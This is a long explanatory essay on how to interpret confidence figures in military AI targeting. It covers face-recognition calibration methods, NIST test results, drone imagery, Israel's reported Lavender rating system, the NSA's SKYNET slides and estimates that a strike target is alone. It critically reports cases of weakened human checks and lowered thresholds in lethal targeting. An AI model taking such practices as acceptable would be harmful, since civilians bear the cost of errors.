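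FairCal sorts the embeddings into 100 clusters of similar faces, without using anyone's ethnicity or sex, and fits a separate curve to each cluster. When the two faces in a pair belong to different clusters, it takes a weighted average of the results from the two curves. The researchers tested it on two public collections, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), with 23,541 usable pairs, and Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), with 890,347. For one version of the FaceNet network on RFW, the average calibration error across four ethnic groups was 6.4 percent with a single curve and 1.4 percent with FairCal. For the more accurate ArcFace network on BFW, the error fell only from 2.6 to 2.5 percent. In one comparison, Black people were 15 times as likely as white people to be part of a false match before the correction, and 1.2 times as likely after it.

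PIC-Score uses likelihood ratios directly. Neto, Sequeira and colleagues (2022), in *PIC-Score*, estimated how often each score occurs among same-person pairs, *g*(*s*), and among different-person pairs, *f*(*s*), and defined the probability of a match as

*g*(*s*) / (*g*(*s*) + *f*(*s*)).

The tests of PIC-Score used five recognition systems on four collections, with half of each collection for training and the other half for testing. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.06 to 2.9 percentage points across the 20 combinations. A rival method, which used the error rate at the nearest threshold as its confidence, had an error of at least 26 points in all but one of them. With ArcFace on a collection of news photographs, PIC-Score's average error was 0.9 points, but its error in the worst bin was 55 points, probably because few pairs fell into that bin.

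These are good results, but the formula assumes that matching and non-matching pairs are equally common. A PIC-Score of 90 percent corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 9. As the first row of the table above shows, this means a 90 percent chance of a match when half the comparisons are true matches, but less than a tenth of a percent when the man could be any of 10,000 people. FairCal's probabilities have a similar limitation, since half the pairs in RFW and a quarter of those in BFW are true matches. Neto and colleagues say that users can replace the equal split with a figure for their own setting. For a targeting system, somebody would have to estimate that figure for each operation, and the displayed probability would depend heavily on the estimate.

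PIC-Score can also combine several pictures by multiplying their likelihood ratios, which assumes that the pictures are independent. If five video frames each have a ratio of 9, the combined ratio is 9⁵, or 59,049, enough to raise a probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 86 percent. But five frames from the same second of blurred video contain nearly the same information, and if the second to fifth add nothing, the true probability is still under a tenth of a percent. In the study's tests, comparing one face with five reference photographs instead of one usually reduced the calibration error, but for one system on one collection it tripled the error, from 1 to 3 points.

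Brown and Russell's Adaptive Calibration, a recent successor to FairCal, replaces FairCal's clusters with a continuous correction based on both the similarity of two faces and where they lie among the embeddings. Brown and Russell measured the Brier score of whichever demographic group scored worst, and averaged it over nine combinations of network and collection. The simplest version scored 0.067, slightly better than FairCal's 0.073.

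The advantage did not hold in every test. On one of the RFW tests, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, FairCal recognised 65.9 percent of true pairs and the best version of Adaptive Calibration recognised 64.9 percent. On the smallest collection, a more flexible version based on a small neural network reduced the share of true pairs that one face recognition network recognised from 89 percent to 47 percent. An army with only a few thousand labelled pairs from its own cameras should probably start with the simplest correction.

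Both methods still need pictures from the place of use. Salvador and colleagues expected FairCal to need further calibration on substantially different data, and called calibration for never-seen data an open problem. Brown and Russell warn that their correction may not transfer to a new population or a new way of acquiring pictures. Even small technical choices can affect accuracy, which rose from 82 to 99 percent on the same benchmark when Brown and Russell recomputed a set of ArcFace embeddings after aligning the faces properly.

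### What the best portrait results show

Face recognition on good portraits is now very accurate. In August 2026 the biometrics company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in all types of police photograph search in NIST's latest results, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. It also claimed over 40 percent fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching visa photographs with border photographs. These are the company's own claims, and the announcement doesn't give the error rates.

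Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, another vendor's summary of earlier NIST tests, gives figures for a gallery of 12 million police photographs. The most accurate system missed 0.12 percent of the people who were in the gallery, at a threshold where 0.3 percent of searches for people not in it returned a false match. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports a miss rate of 0.15 percent for the Japanese company NEC at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

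The 0.3 percent is the chance that someone who isn't in the gallery is matched to anyone in it, so these systems are far better than the one in the 63 percent example. If the comparisons were independent, the false match rate would be about 1 in 4 billion per comparison. But the base rate still matters. Suppose a camera films 100,000 people, of whom 100 are in the gallery, and works as well as in the test. It finds all or nearly all of the 100, but it also reports about 300 people who aren't in the gallery, so about three out of four matches are wrong.

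NIST's tests also have limits as evidence about a particular product. Knott and colleagues point out that not all vendors submit their software, that NIST doesn't test cloud services, and that outsiders can't examine its test pictures. NIST keeps the pictures secret to stop vendors from tuning their software to the test.

Old or poor-quality pictures cause problems even in these collections. In its 2018 evaluation, NIST found error rates below 0.2 percent for the best systems on good portraits. But for at least 10 percent of images, mostly poor-quality ones or ones of people who had aged significantly, the right person's score often could not be distinguished from that of a false match, and a human had to decide. Software has improved since, so the share is probably lower now.

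Error rates also differ between demographic groups. NIST's 2019 study found that, for many but not all of the algorithms it tested, these differences were much larger for false matches than for misses. NIST's demographics page attributes many misses to photography, such as too little light on dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person. False matches happen mainly because two people look alike, and the rate differs between groups even when the pictures are pristine, possibly because the training data contained too few people from some groups. Better cameras would therefore reduce misses more than false matches.

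An army needs the false match rate for the local population rather than a worldwide average. A gallery of suspects from one district consists largely of men of similar age and origin, and so do the people walking past the camera. NIST comes closer to this situation by measuring false matches between people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It warns that searches magnify differences in false match rates between groups when both the gallery and the people searched for include a group with a higher rate. If the local false match rate is ten times the advertised rate, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 becomes 100, and the probability in the 1-in-10,000 case falls from 9 to 1 percent.

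A gap in error rates between groups can also come from the test pictures. Knott and colleagues found that Amazon Rekognition and Verigram, the two most accurate services on pictures of celebrities, had markedly higher error rates for Asian women in that set. The pattern was different among Olympic athletes, so the researchers thought it prudent to assume that much of the bias lay in the photographs. An army would learn little from a single test on foreign celebrities about which local people its software confuses.

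### From portraits to drone footage

A drone's camera rarely gets a close, front-on picture of a face. The person may be hundreds of metres away, below the camera, moving, and looking at the ground. If a picture 4,000 pixels wide covers 40 metres, each pixel covers a centimetre, and a face 16 centimetres wide is 16 pixels across. All five services were less accurate on Knott and colleagues' collection of athletes than on celebrities. About a tenth of the athletes' faces were smaller than 64 pixels, although goggles, grimaces and awkward poses also contributed to the lower accuracy.

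Rosenzweig and Pacholska write that face recognition succeeds more than 99 percent of the time in ideal conditions, but that the error rate can reach 20 percent or more when a picture is taken in motion or lacks a clear background. Neto and colleagues found a similar gap between image collections. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, ArcFace missed 0.05 percent of true pairs in a collection of high-resolution frontal portraits and 10 percent in a collection with many low-quality pictures and very young faces.

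In the 2010s, NIST's *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* tested 36 prototype algorithms from 16 suppliers and found that recognizing faces in video was much harder than in traditional portraits. Even finding the faces is difficult, because a scene may contain none or many, at very different sizes. According to Biometric Update's *NIST report reveals the difficulties of identifying faces in video images*, NIST thought video might match the accuracy of still photographs, but only with better image collection. An airport can improve its camera positions and lighting, but a drone crew has much less control over either.

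The software is now a decade old, and NIST has designed a harder test for its successors. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* includes outdoor video from 300 metres or more, where moving air can distort the picture, and from elevated cameras angled steeply down. According to NIST's slides on the test, some of the people never face the camera directly, but video supplies many frames, so the software may catch a single good view.

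IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, has funded work on the same problem through its Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range programme (BRIAR), which aims to recognise people from far away and from above. *TransFIRA+* (2026) scores how recognisable a person is in each frame, so that software can give more weight to the useful frames. For people's bodies in BRIAR data, it uses a standard calibration curve to spread similarity scores between 0 and 1. According to the paper, the curve is used to set these weights, not to estimate probabilities. A score of 0.9 from such a method would look like a 90 percent match on a screen, although it is meant to help decide which frames count.

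Poor pictures can make a match weaker evidence, as an invented example shows. On portraits, a system catches 99 percent of true pairs with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, which gives a likelihood ratio of 99,000. On drone footage, the same threshold catches only 20 percent of true pairs. If the false match rate stays the same, the ratio is still 20,000, so a match is strong evidence and the army's main problem is missed targets. A commander who is missing four out of five targets will want a lower threshold. Suppose the unit lowers it until the system catches 80 percent of true pairs, and the false match rate rises to 1 in 100. The ratio drops to 80. For a man with a 1 in 100 chance of being the target beforehand, a match now means a 45 percent chance, compared with 99.9 percent for a match between portraits at the original threshold.

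Good results on portraits therefore apply only partly to drone footage. They are evidence that the software can tell faces apart when an image has enough detail, and that a clear frontal frame from a drone may be very useful for identification. They don't establish the miss rate at 300 metres, the false match rate between blurred faces, or the right threshold in either case.

### Documented military uses

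Armed forces have used biometrics for over two decades, starting on a large scale in Afghanistan. Rosenzweig and Pacholska say the aim there was to protect troops. They also describe how face recognition has been used to identify the dead and prisoners of war in Ukraine, and hostages in Gaza. A mistake in these settings can cause great distress or wrongful detention, but there is usually time to check a match against other evidence.

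The New York Times reported in March 2024 that the Israeli military was using facial recognition in Gaza and that the system had wrongly flagged the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha. Soldiers detained him at a checkpoint in November 2023 and released him after questioning. The military declined to discuss its intelligence capabilities. Scanning everyone who passes a checkpoint is a search with a low base rate, like the camera that films 100,000 people, so even very good software can be expected to produce some false matches. Questioning gives soldiers a chance to discover the mistake, which they would not have after a strike.

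Much less is public about face recognition in weapons. Rosenzweig and Pacholska write that some states already have drones that use face recognition to acquire targets, but that little is known about its use in attacks. The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, described earlier, is a reported exception. Biometric Update's *US military says it can put facial recognition into robot drones* relays a New Scientist report on an $800,000 contract for the software company RealNetworks to integrate its SAFR face recognition platform with US Air Force drones. The drones were meant for expeditionary roles, including special operations, and the work would "open the opportunity for real-time autonomous response by the robot". The article mentions no attack by these drones based on a match. It also mentions a 2021 United Nations report on armed drones in Libya's civil war. Those drones allegedly had face recognition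 software too.

Rosenzweig and Pacholska know of no unclassified information on the threshold any army requires for using face recognition on the battlefield. Without the threshold, and the error rates at that threshold on the army's own pictures, outsiders can't work out how much to trust a match. They also can't tell whether a 90 on a military screen would be a rescaled similarity score, a calibrated probability with an assumed base rate, or something else.

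In defence of such systems, Rosenzweig and Pacholska argue that armies use biometrics to complement other intelligence, and that face recognition would usually not be the only basis for a soldier's decision. Intelligence that narrows 10,000 possible men to ten raises the final probability as much as making the software a thousand times better at telling people apart. But the other intelligence has to be independent of the face, or the two will overlap, as the evidence against Christo did. If an analyst starts watching a house because a man there resembles the photograph, a match with that photograph adds much less than the likelihood ratio suggests.

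## What does 90 percent accuracy mean for a system that rates people as suspected fighters?

The 90 percent accuracy reported for Lavender, the Israeli system that rates people in Gaza, most likely means that officers checked a sample of the people it had flagged and judged nine in ten to be affiliated with Hamas. This figure measures precision, so it already accounts for the base rate. It doesn't give the chance that a particular man on the list is a fighter, because people near the threshold are probably wrongly flagged more often than average, and "affiliated with Hamas" can include a police officer or a rescue worker.

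### What Israeli officers described

Most of what is publicly known about the 90 percent figure comes from +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), a joint investigation with its sister publication Local Call. In it, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described using AI to produce targets in the war that began in October 2023.

By their account, Lavender processes surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rates almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be militants. It learns from the records of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looks for similar records in the rest of the population. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a machine of this kind and gives examples of features that raise a person's rating, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant,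 changing phones every few months and changing addresses frequently. People who flee bombing also change phones and addresses, so those changes probably became weaker evidence once the war began.

The officers said that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer built the case against each one by hand. After the Hamas attack of October 7, the army decided that any member of Hamas's armed wing could be bombed at home. The number of targets grew from a few dozen to tens of thousands, and the army did not know who most of the junior members were because it had not routinely tracked them.

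Lavender was at first only an aid to analysts. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that it had classified 90 percent of them correctly. The army then approved its widespread use, and officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind each name. A senior officer, "B.", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to check that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women. He said the system produced 37,000 potential targets at its peak.

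The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One of them, "E.", said the massive bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two of the war, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came two weeks in.

The 90 percent figure also applied only to the people flagged. Two officers said that during the first weeks the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so most of the dead could be civilians even if the list had no errors.

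### The military's account

Israel's military, the IDF, rejects this description. In a statement to the Guardian, it said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. IDF directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law.

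Both sides could be right about the directives, because the IDF may require a check that some of its officers skip. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The IDF's claim that Lavender makes no predictions is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained, the commander of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. *Data-driven deaths*, in the newspaper The National, later quoted the military as saying that Lavender "creates a recommendation for who the intelligence officer should look into".

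A Washington Post investigation from late 2024, reprinted by the NZ Herald, supports other parts of the officers' account. Three people familiar with the systems said Lavender scores how likely each person is to belong to a militant group. Two said the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate a prediction, and cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people without corroborating the predictions. But the Post also reported that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommended target, so the 20-second checks may have been common in some units and not used in others.

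The evidence that a rating exists is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence for the 90 percent figure is weaker. Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, also reports that random sampling produced this figure, but it probably relies on the same officers' account. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, points out that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. According to Human Rights Watch's *Gaza*, the military did not answer the detailed questions the organisation sent it in May 2024.

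### What the sample measured

If the officers' account is accurate, the staff drew their sample from people Lavender had already selected, so the 90 percent share they confirmed is the list's precision. The base-rate calculation from the earlier example of 10,000 residents therefore doesn't apply to it. If Lavender had wrongly flagged 10 percent of the civilians in a population of 2.3 million, it would have flagged well over 200,000 civilians, about six times the number of people on the whole list.

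If Lavender correctly flagged 90 percent of the 37,000 people, it would have put the other 3,700 on a target list by mistake. They would make up less than 0.2 percent of Gaza's civilians, so by this measure the software was very selective despite the number of errors. The sample does not show how many fighters Lavender missed, because nobody had to check anyone it had not selected.

The size of the sample limits how exact the 90 percent can be. For a sample of 300, the usual margin of error is

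1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 300) = 3.4 percentage points,

so the true precision could easily lie anywhere between about 87 and 93 percent. On a list of 37,000, that is a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people wrongly flagged.

The margin of error covers only chance in which names were sampled, and mistakes by the checkers could matter more. +972 Magazine does not explain how they decided whether Lavender was right. Suppose that only 80 percent of the people on the list were really members, and that the checkers confirmed all of these but also wrongly confirmed half of the others. They would have reported a precision of 90 percent. This could happen if they looked at the same phone records and contacts as the software, since a record that misled the software would tend to mislead them too. The reported precision could also be too low if the checkers rejected some real members for lack of proof.

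### People near the threshold

An average of 90 percent can include groups for whom the system is right much more or less often. Suppose Lavender was right about 97 percent of the 20,000 people with the highest ratings, or 19,400 people. To be right about 90 percent of all 37,000 people on the list, it would have to be right about 33,300. It would therefore be right about only 13,900 of the other 17,000, or about 82 percent.

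The table below splits these 17,000 into two groups and adds the people who would join the list if the army lowered the threshold from 70 to 60. The ratings and numbers are invented.

| Rating | People | Correct | Share correct in this group | Share correct in the list down to this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 20,000 | 19,400 | 97% | 97% |
| 80 to 89 | 10,000 | 8,800 | 88% | 94% |
| 70 to 79 | 7,000 | 5,100 | 73% | 90% |
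| 60 to 69 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 50% | 83% |

Lowering the threshold to 60 adds 8,000 targets, half of whom are not militants. The average accuracy falls only from 90 to 83 percent because it also includes thousands of people who are more likely to be militants. A commander deciding whether to lower the threshold should look at the accuracy among the people it adds rather than the overall average.

According to B, the army did lower the threshold. He said they were under constant pressure to produce more targets, and on days without enough targets rated high enough to authorise a strike, "we attacked at a lower threshold". A sample drawn at the old threshold contains nobody from the group that a lower one adds. Even for people just above the old threshold, it gives only a rough estimate. In the example, a random sample of 300 from the original list would include about 57 people rated 70 to 79,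 and the 73 percent figure for that group would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

An army could handle this by checking a new sample from the lowest group each time it moved the threshold, but nothing in the officers' accounts suggests that this happened. One officer said that mistakes "were treated statistically" and that even if an officer wasn't sure the machine was right in a given case, he knew it was fine statistically. That reasoning works for predicting the total number of errors on a list, but it doesn't justify treating a man rated 71 the same as a man rated 99.

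The senior officer defended the approach by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a fair point, since angry and exhausted people also make mistakes, and nobody has published the precision of the target lists that Israeli officers drew up by hand. But a comparison between the software and soldiers would have to use the cases in which the army relied on the software, including those near the threshold.

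### The claim of 80 percent confidence

The National reported in a July 2025 investigation that Israel routinely ran its AI systems with confidence as low as 80 percent that a target was legitimate. It names two experts in support, both outsiders. Chris Daniels, an AI specialist and former British army officer with connections in the Israeli military, said that operators might accept 83.5 percent, and that the figure could be 95 percent for a low-value target and as low as 60 percent for a high-value one. David Kovar, a specialist with US defence contracts, had information suggesting that 80 percent was enough for a shot at someone moving between buildings.

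The 80 percent figure is best treated as a second-hand claim, because the article does not say that either man used the systems, and it reports part of what Daniels said as something he had been told. The article also quotes an unnamed Israeli source involved in AI and intelligence-gathering, who called the idea that AI was killing lots of innocent people "fantastical".

The 80 percent minimum, if true, would not contradict the 90 percent figure, because the minimum applies to each person and the 90 percent is an average over a list. If the scores were well calibrated, a list with that minimum would have an average precision above 80 percent, since it would also include people scored at 95 or 99.

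It is less clear what the 80 would be a percentage of. The National describes a screen that shows a percentage for confirming the target and a separate suspicion score that suggests his seniority. The officers in +972 Magazine's account described a single rating for the likelihood of being a militant. A figure for confirming the target might refer to his identity, his membership, or a mixture of the two, and reporting it to a decimal place, as in 83.5, doesn't settle which.

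If Daniels is right about the sliding scale, the least certain strikes could have been the ones that killed the most bystanders. At 60 percent, two in five of the people attacked as senior commanders would be someone else, even with perfect calibration. +972 Magazine's sources said the army accepted the most civilian deaths for these targets, more than 100 in several cases.

### Why a rating of 80 may not mean 80 percent

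The way such software learns makes it hard to turn a rating into a probability. Human Rights Watch analysed a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI and believes it describes either Lavender or a tool with the same underlying technology. The method, positive-unlabelled learning, starts with a list of known members (the positives) and a much larger group of people whose membership is unknown (the unlabelled). Most people in the second group are civilians, but it also includes the hidden members the army wants to find.

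A program trained to tell these two groups apart estimates the chance that a person is on the list of known members, which is lower than the chance that he is a member. If the known members are typical of all members, and *c* is the share of members whom the army already knows, then

chance of being on the list = *c* × chance of being a member.

Suppose the army knows a quarter of the members. A man with an 80 percent chance of being a member then gets a raw score of 20 percent. Engineers can correct this by dividing the score by *c*, the share of members the army knows, but to do so they have to estimate how many members it hasn't found. If they think the army knows a quarter when it really knows half, they will turn a raw score of 20 percent into 80 percent when the right figure is 40.

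This mistake does not change the order of the people on the list, so the software could still be good at suggesting whom to investigate. Human Rights Watch says that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That seems too strong for the ranking, which staff can test by checking the people at the top, but it fairly describes a probability based on an unknown *c*.

The known members were probably not typical either. Since Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, its list presumably consisted of more senior or more active ones. The army then used Lavender mainly to find juniors, whose calls and contacts may look more like those of ordinary residents. The manual check is better evidence than the rating here, because it examined people the software had selected.

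### What counted as a correct answer

A precision of 90 percent means the software's ratings matched somebody's definition nine times out of ten. +972 Magazine's article gives two versions of that definition. In one passage, the sample showed 90 percent accuracy in identifying "an individual's affiliation with Hamas". In another, the remaining 10 percent were not members of Hamas's military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so thousands of people could have been affiliated with it without belonging to its military wing.

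The reported accuracy could depend heavily on whether checkers were looking for fighters or for anyone affiliated with Hamas. Suppose a sample of 300 contained 225 members of the armed wing, 45 police officers and rescue workers employed by the Hamas government, and 30 people with no connection to Hamas. Checkers would report 90 percent accuracy if they counted any affiliation, but 75 percent if they counted only fighters.

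Two of the officers said the definition of a Hamas operative drifted. According to B., the army sometimes broadened it, and the machine then began to flag civil defence staff and police officers, who "don't really endanger soldiers". A source who had worked with the data science team said the software's training data included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry. He worried that the software had learned to look for the communication patterns of civilians. If the checkers used the same broad definition, broadening it would not have lowered the measured precision and might have raised it.

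The IDF's own statement sets a narrower standard, defining a lawful target as a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or a person who directly participates in hostilities. Human Rights Watch objects that Lavender's criteria come from an algorithm's patterns, not the laws of war. An army could partly meet this objection by training and checking the software against the legal definition, but only if its records contained the relevant facts. A call log shows whom a man talks to but usually not whether he fights, and a person who left the group two years ago may still have the same friends.

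The Washington Post reported an example of this last problem. Soldiers used face recognition to compare photographs of people in their homes with images of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but a correct match could still give someone an outdated label, and some soldiers were concerned that nobody had confirmed that the people were still active members.

A different kind of error arises because much of the data comes from phones, and the army has to infer who is carrying them. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred because a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a random man, whom the army then bombed at home. If a manual check looked only at the name on file, it would have counted such a case as correct, and the 90 percent figure would overstate how often the army attacked the right person.

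The 20-second check that the target was a man could detect that a phone had passed to a wife, but not to a brother. It would have helped most if the errors were as likely to be women as men. It would then have removed five of the ten errors in a list of 100 people, leaving five among 95. But the possible errors include police officers and rescue workers, who are mostly men, as well as brothers and sons. If only one of the ten errors was a woman, the check would have achieved very little, leaving nine errors among 99 people.

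### SKYNET and the search of a whole country

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tested a system called SKYNET that produced a figure much more impressive than 90 percent at first glance, but much weaker evidence about each person. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the agency's slides from June 2012. NSA analysts wanted to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leadership by looking for phones that moved and made calls like those of known couriers. They searched about 55 million "selectors" (identifiers such as phone numbers) that had appeared in Pakistan and stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan.

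The analysts had seven phone identities of known couriers. They held back each one in turn, trained the software on the others, and compared its score for the one held back with its scores for 100,000 random Pakistani phone identities, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. With the threshold set to catch half of the couriers, a simple method that measured distance from the average courier had a false positive rate of 20 percent at best. A random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, cut the rate to 0.18 percent. With extra training data from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", it fell to 0.008 percent.

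There were so many phones that even a rate of 0.18 percent would wrongly flag about 99,000 selectors, and a rate of 0.008 percent about 4,400. The precision depends on how many couriers there were, which the slides don't give.

| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged | Precision with 100 couriers | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.008% | 4,400 | 1.1% | 10% | 53% |

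The officers' account implies that Lavender's false positive rate was close to the 0.18 percent in the first row. Its precision could still be 90 percent because, by the army's definition, tens of thousands of Gaza's 2.3 million people were militants. By contrast, presumably few of the 55 million phones in SKYNET's data belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. Even at the lower false positive rate, SKYNET's precision would have reached 90 percent only if there had been about 79,000 couriers.

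Critics also attacked the test itself. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group told Ars Technica that the NSA's methods were "ridiculously optimistic". *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (The Hacker News, 2016) quotes him as saying that there were very few known terrorists with whom to train and test the model, and that the agency may have used the same records for both. According to the slides, the analysts left each courier out of the training data before testing the model on that courier, which partly answers the concern about reused records. The small sample remains a problem, because if a threshold sits at the middle score of seven couriers, the share of other couriers who score above it could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 82 percent.

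The lowest false positive rate is also based on only eight wrongly flagged selectors, or 0.008 percent of 100,000. Allowing for chance, the number of wrong flags among 55 million could be from about 1,900 to 8,700. The results also depend heavily on the comparison group. On an earlier slide, the simple method did much worse when the analysts compared the couriers only with selectors that had stayed within the region and did not belong to the US or its closest intelligence partners.

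The most notorious result concerns Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Ars Technica called him the program's highest-rated target, but the slide describes his selector only as probably the highest-scoring among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. It labels him a member of al-Qaeda and also records that he worked for Al Jazeera. Journalists who interview militants travel to the same places and meet the same people as couriers do, so the software may have correctly found the behaviour it was designed to detect. In that case, the behaviour was a poor guide to who was a courier, and the analysts had no reason to treat a high score as proof of membership.

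The system seemed able to produce leads. Of the 500 selectors with the highest scores, 21 were already under NSA surveillance, compared with an expected 0.64 in a random 500. This suggests that the ranking was much better than chance at finding phones that interested the agency, but it does not mean that the 21 were couriers or that the other 479 were not. The slides call the results preliminary.

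Nobody has publicly shown that a SKYNET score contributed to an attack, though Ars Technica suggested that the program might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* cautioned that the NSA might have refined or abandoned the method since making the slides. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that such a program selected targets alone, and more likely that analysts used it as one source among several. It adds that belonging to a suspect network is not enough to make a person a lawful target, so even a real link to a courier would not have been sufficient. The 99,000 figure counts the phones that the software would have wrongly flagged at one setting, not the people who were investigated or attacked.

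## Can an algorithm estimate the chance that a target is alone?

An algorithm can estimate the chance that a target is alone, but only for a particular area at a particular moment. How good the estimate is depends on how well the army can find out who is inside the buildings there. Even an accurate estimate of 87 percent doesn't indicate how many people are nearby in the other 13 percent of cases, which could be one passer-by or a family of eight.

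### What 87 percent would be a share of

If the 87 is a calibrated probability, the target was alone in 87 percent of the scenes that received this figure. To check that, testers need past scenes in which they know whether the target was alone, and they have to decide what "alone" means. It could mean that no one else was in the camera's picture, in the courtyard, in the house, or within reach of the weapon. A commander deciding on a strike needs to know the last of these.

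The estimated chance that a target is alone can depend heavily on the area considered. Suppose the software gives 87 percent for a circle with a radius of 10 metres, and people are scattered around the neighbourhood at random. A 20-metre circle has four times the area, so the chance that it contains nobody else is 0.87⁴, or 57 percent. A 30-metre circle has nine times the area, so the chance is 0.87⁹, or 29 percent. People actually gather in homes and shops, so the real figures would differ, but a wider circle can never make it more likely that the target is alone. A unit that switches to a larger bomb therefore needs a new estimate, even if nobody has moved.

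The probability that a target is alone also doesn't distinguish between fighters and civilians, since the target is not alone if either a second fighter or a child is in the courtyard. A commander who wants to know whether civilians are present needs a different estimate. To produce it, the software has to classify people as fighters or civilians, which involves all the difficulties of rating suspects.

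Testers can't use the video that the software analysed to check whether a target was really alone, because it wouldn't show anyone hidden from the camera. In a trial with volunteers in a mock village, testers would know who was in each room, but the volunteers may not behave like families in a war. After a real strike, testers would have to work out who was there from survivors, hospitals and rubble, which is much harder and less reliable.

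### People the camera cannot see

When an ordinary camera shows nobody else, the man may be alone, or the others may be indoors. How much an empty picture is worth depends on how often the camera would have shown somebody if somebody had been there. If *a* is the chance that the man is alone before anyone looks, and *d* is the chance that the camera shows at least one other person when others are present, then

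P(alone | nobody else seen) = *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)).

Suppose a target is alone half the time, and the software detects company in 85 percent of the cases where he has it and never reports a person who isn't there. If it detects no one else, the chance that he is alone rises from 50 to 87 percent. But if the engineers measured the 85 percent rate in the daytime, when people go in and out, it will be too high at night. If the rate falls to 40 percent because the family is asleep, detecting no one else means only a 63 percent chance that he is alone. The screen would still show 87 percent unless someone had adjusted the software for the lower rate.

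Looking again for other people near a target helps less than it seems to, because whatever hides someone from the first look can also hide them from later ones. If each look had an independent 40 percent chance of revealing a person, four looks would reveal that person 87 percent of the time. The chance is lower for a baby asleep in a back room, who is as hard to see on the fourth look as on the first.

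Armies usually address this problem by watching a target for days instead of minutes, which they call pattern-of-life observation. Analysts record who comes and goes, and when, until they can predict when the target will be alone. Watching for longer can reveal a family that a short look would miss, because someone eventually does something visible outside, such as hanging out the washing.

It also gives the 87 percent a clear meaning. If analysts watched the courtyard on 15 mornings and saw the man alone at six o'clock on 13 of them, the share is 87 percent. But 15 mornings are a small sample, and the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 98 percent. The figure also assumes that tomorrow will be like the past two weeks, so it doesn't account for relatives who have just fled the next town and moved in.

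### From the estimate to the impact

The figure for being alone can go out of date while a missile is in the air. Suppose the 87 percent is right at the moment of the estimate, and people arrive at the courtyard at random, once every 30 minutes on average. If nobody leaves, the chance that the man is still alone after *t* minutes is

0.87 × exp(−*t*/30).

The chance that the target is alone would then be 84 percent after one minute, 74 percent after five and 62 percent after ten. It would drop much faster in a busy street and might hardly change in an isolated farmhouse. An operator therefore needs to know whether the 87 percent applies now or at the moment of impact and, if at impact, how long the software assumes the weapon will take to arrive.

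Continuous observation can reduce the harm from an old estimate, because the crew may see a child approach and steer the weapon away. It doesn't protect people who were inside all along, or anyone who arrives when the weapon is too close to divert.

### How many people, and how badly

Two sites can have the same 87 percent chance that the target is alone but very different risks. If a single guard is with him the other 13 percent of the time, the expected number of other people is 0.13. If 40 people are sheltering in the building the other 13 percent of the time, the expected number is 5.2. An army that limits the civilian deaths it will accept for each target, as Israel reportedly did, needs to estimate how many people are present, and it can't do that from the chance that the target is alone.

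How many of the people present would be harmed depends on the weapon, the direction it comes from, and what the walls are made of. US collateral damage estimation combines the weapon's effects with what planners know about the people and buildings around the target. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the US military already does extensive modelling to choose the best weapon for certain types of target. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit group, told the magazine that AI could improve models of damage to civilian infrastructure by taking better account of local building materials and terrain.

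Repeated tests of bombs against concrete walls help engineers estimate a blast's effects, but such tests can't show who is behind a particular wall on a given night. A precise blast model can make the whole estimate look precise even when its weakest input is a guess about occupancy.

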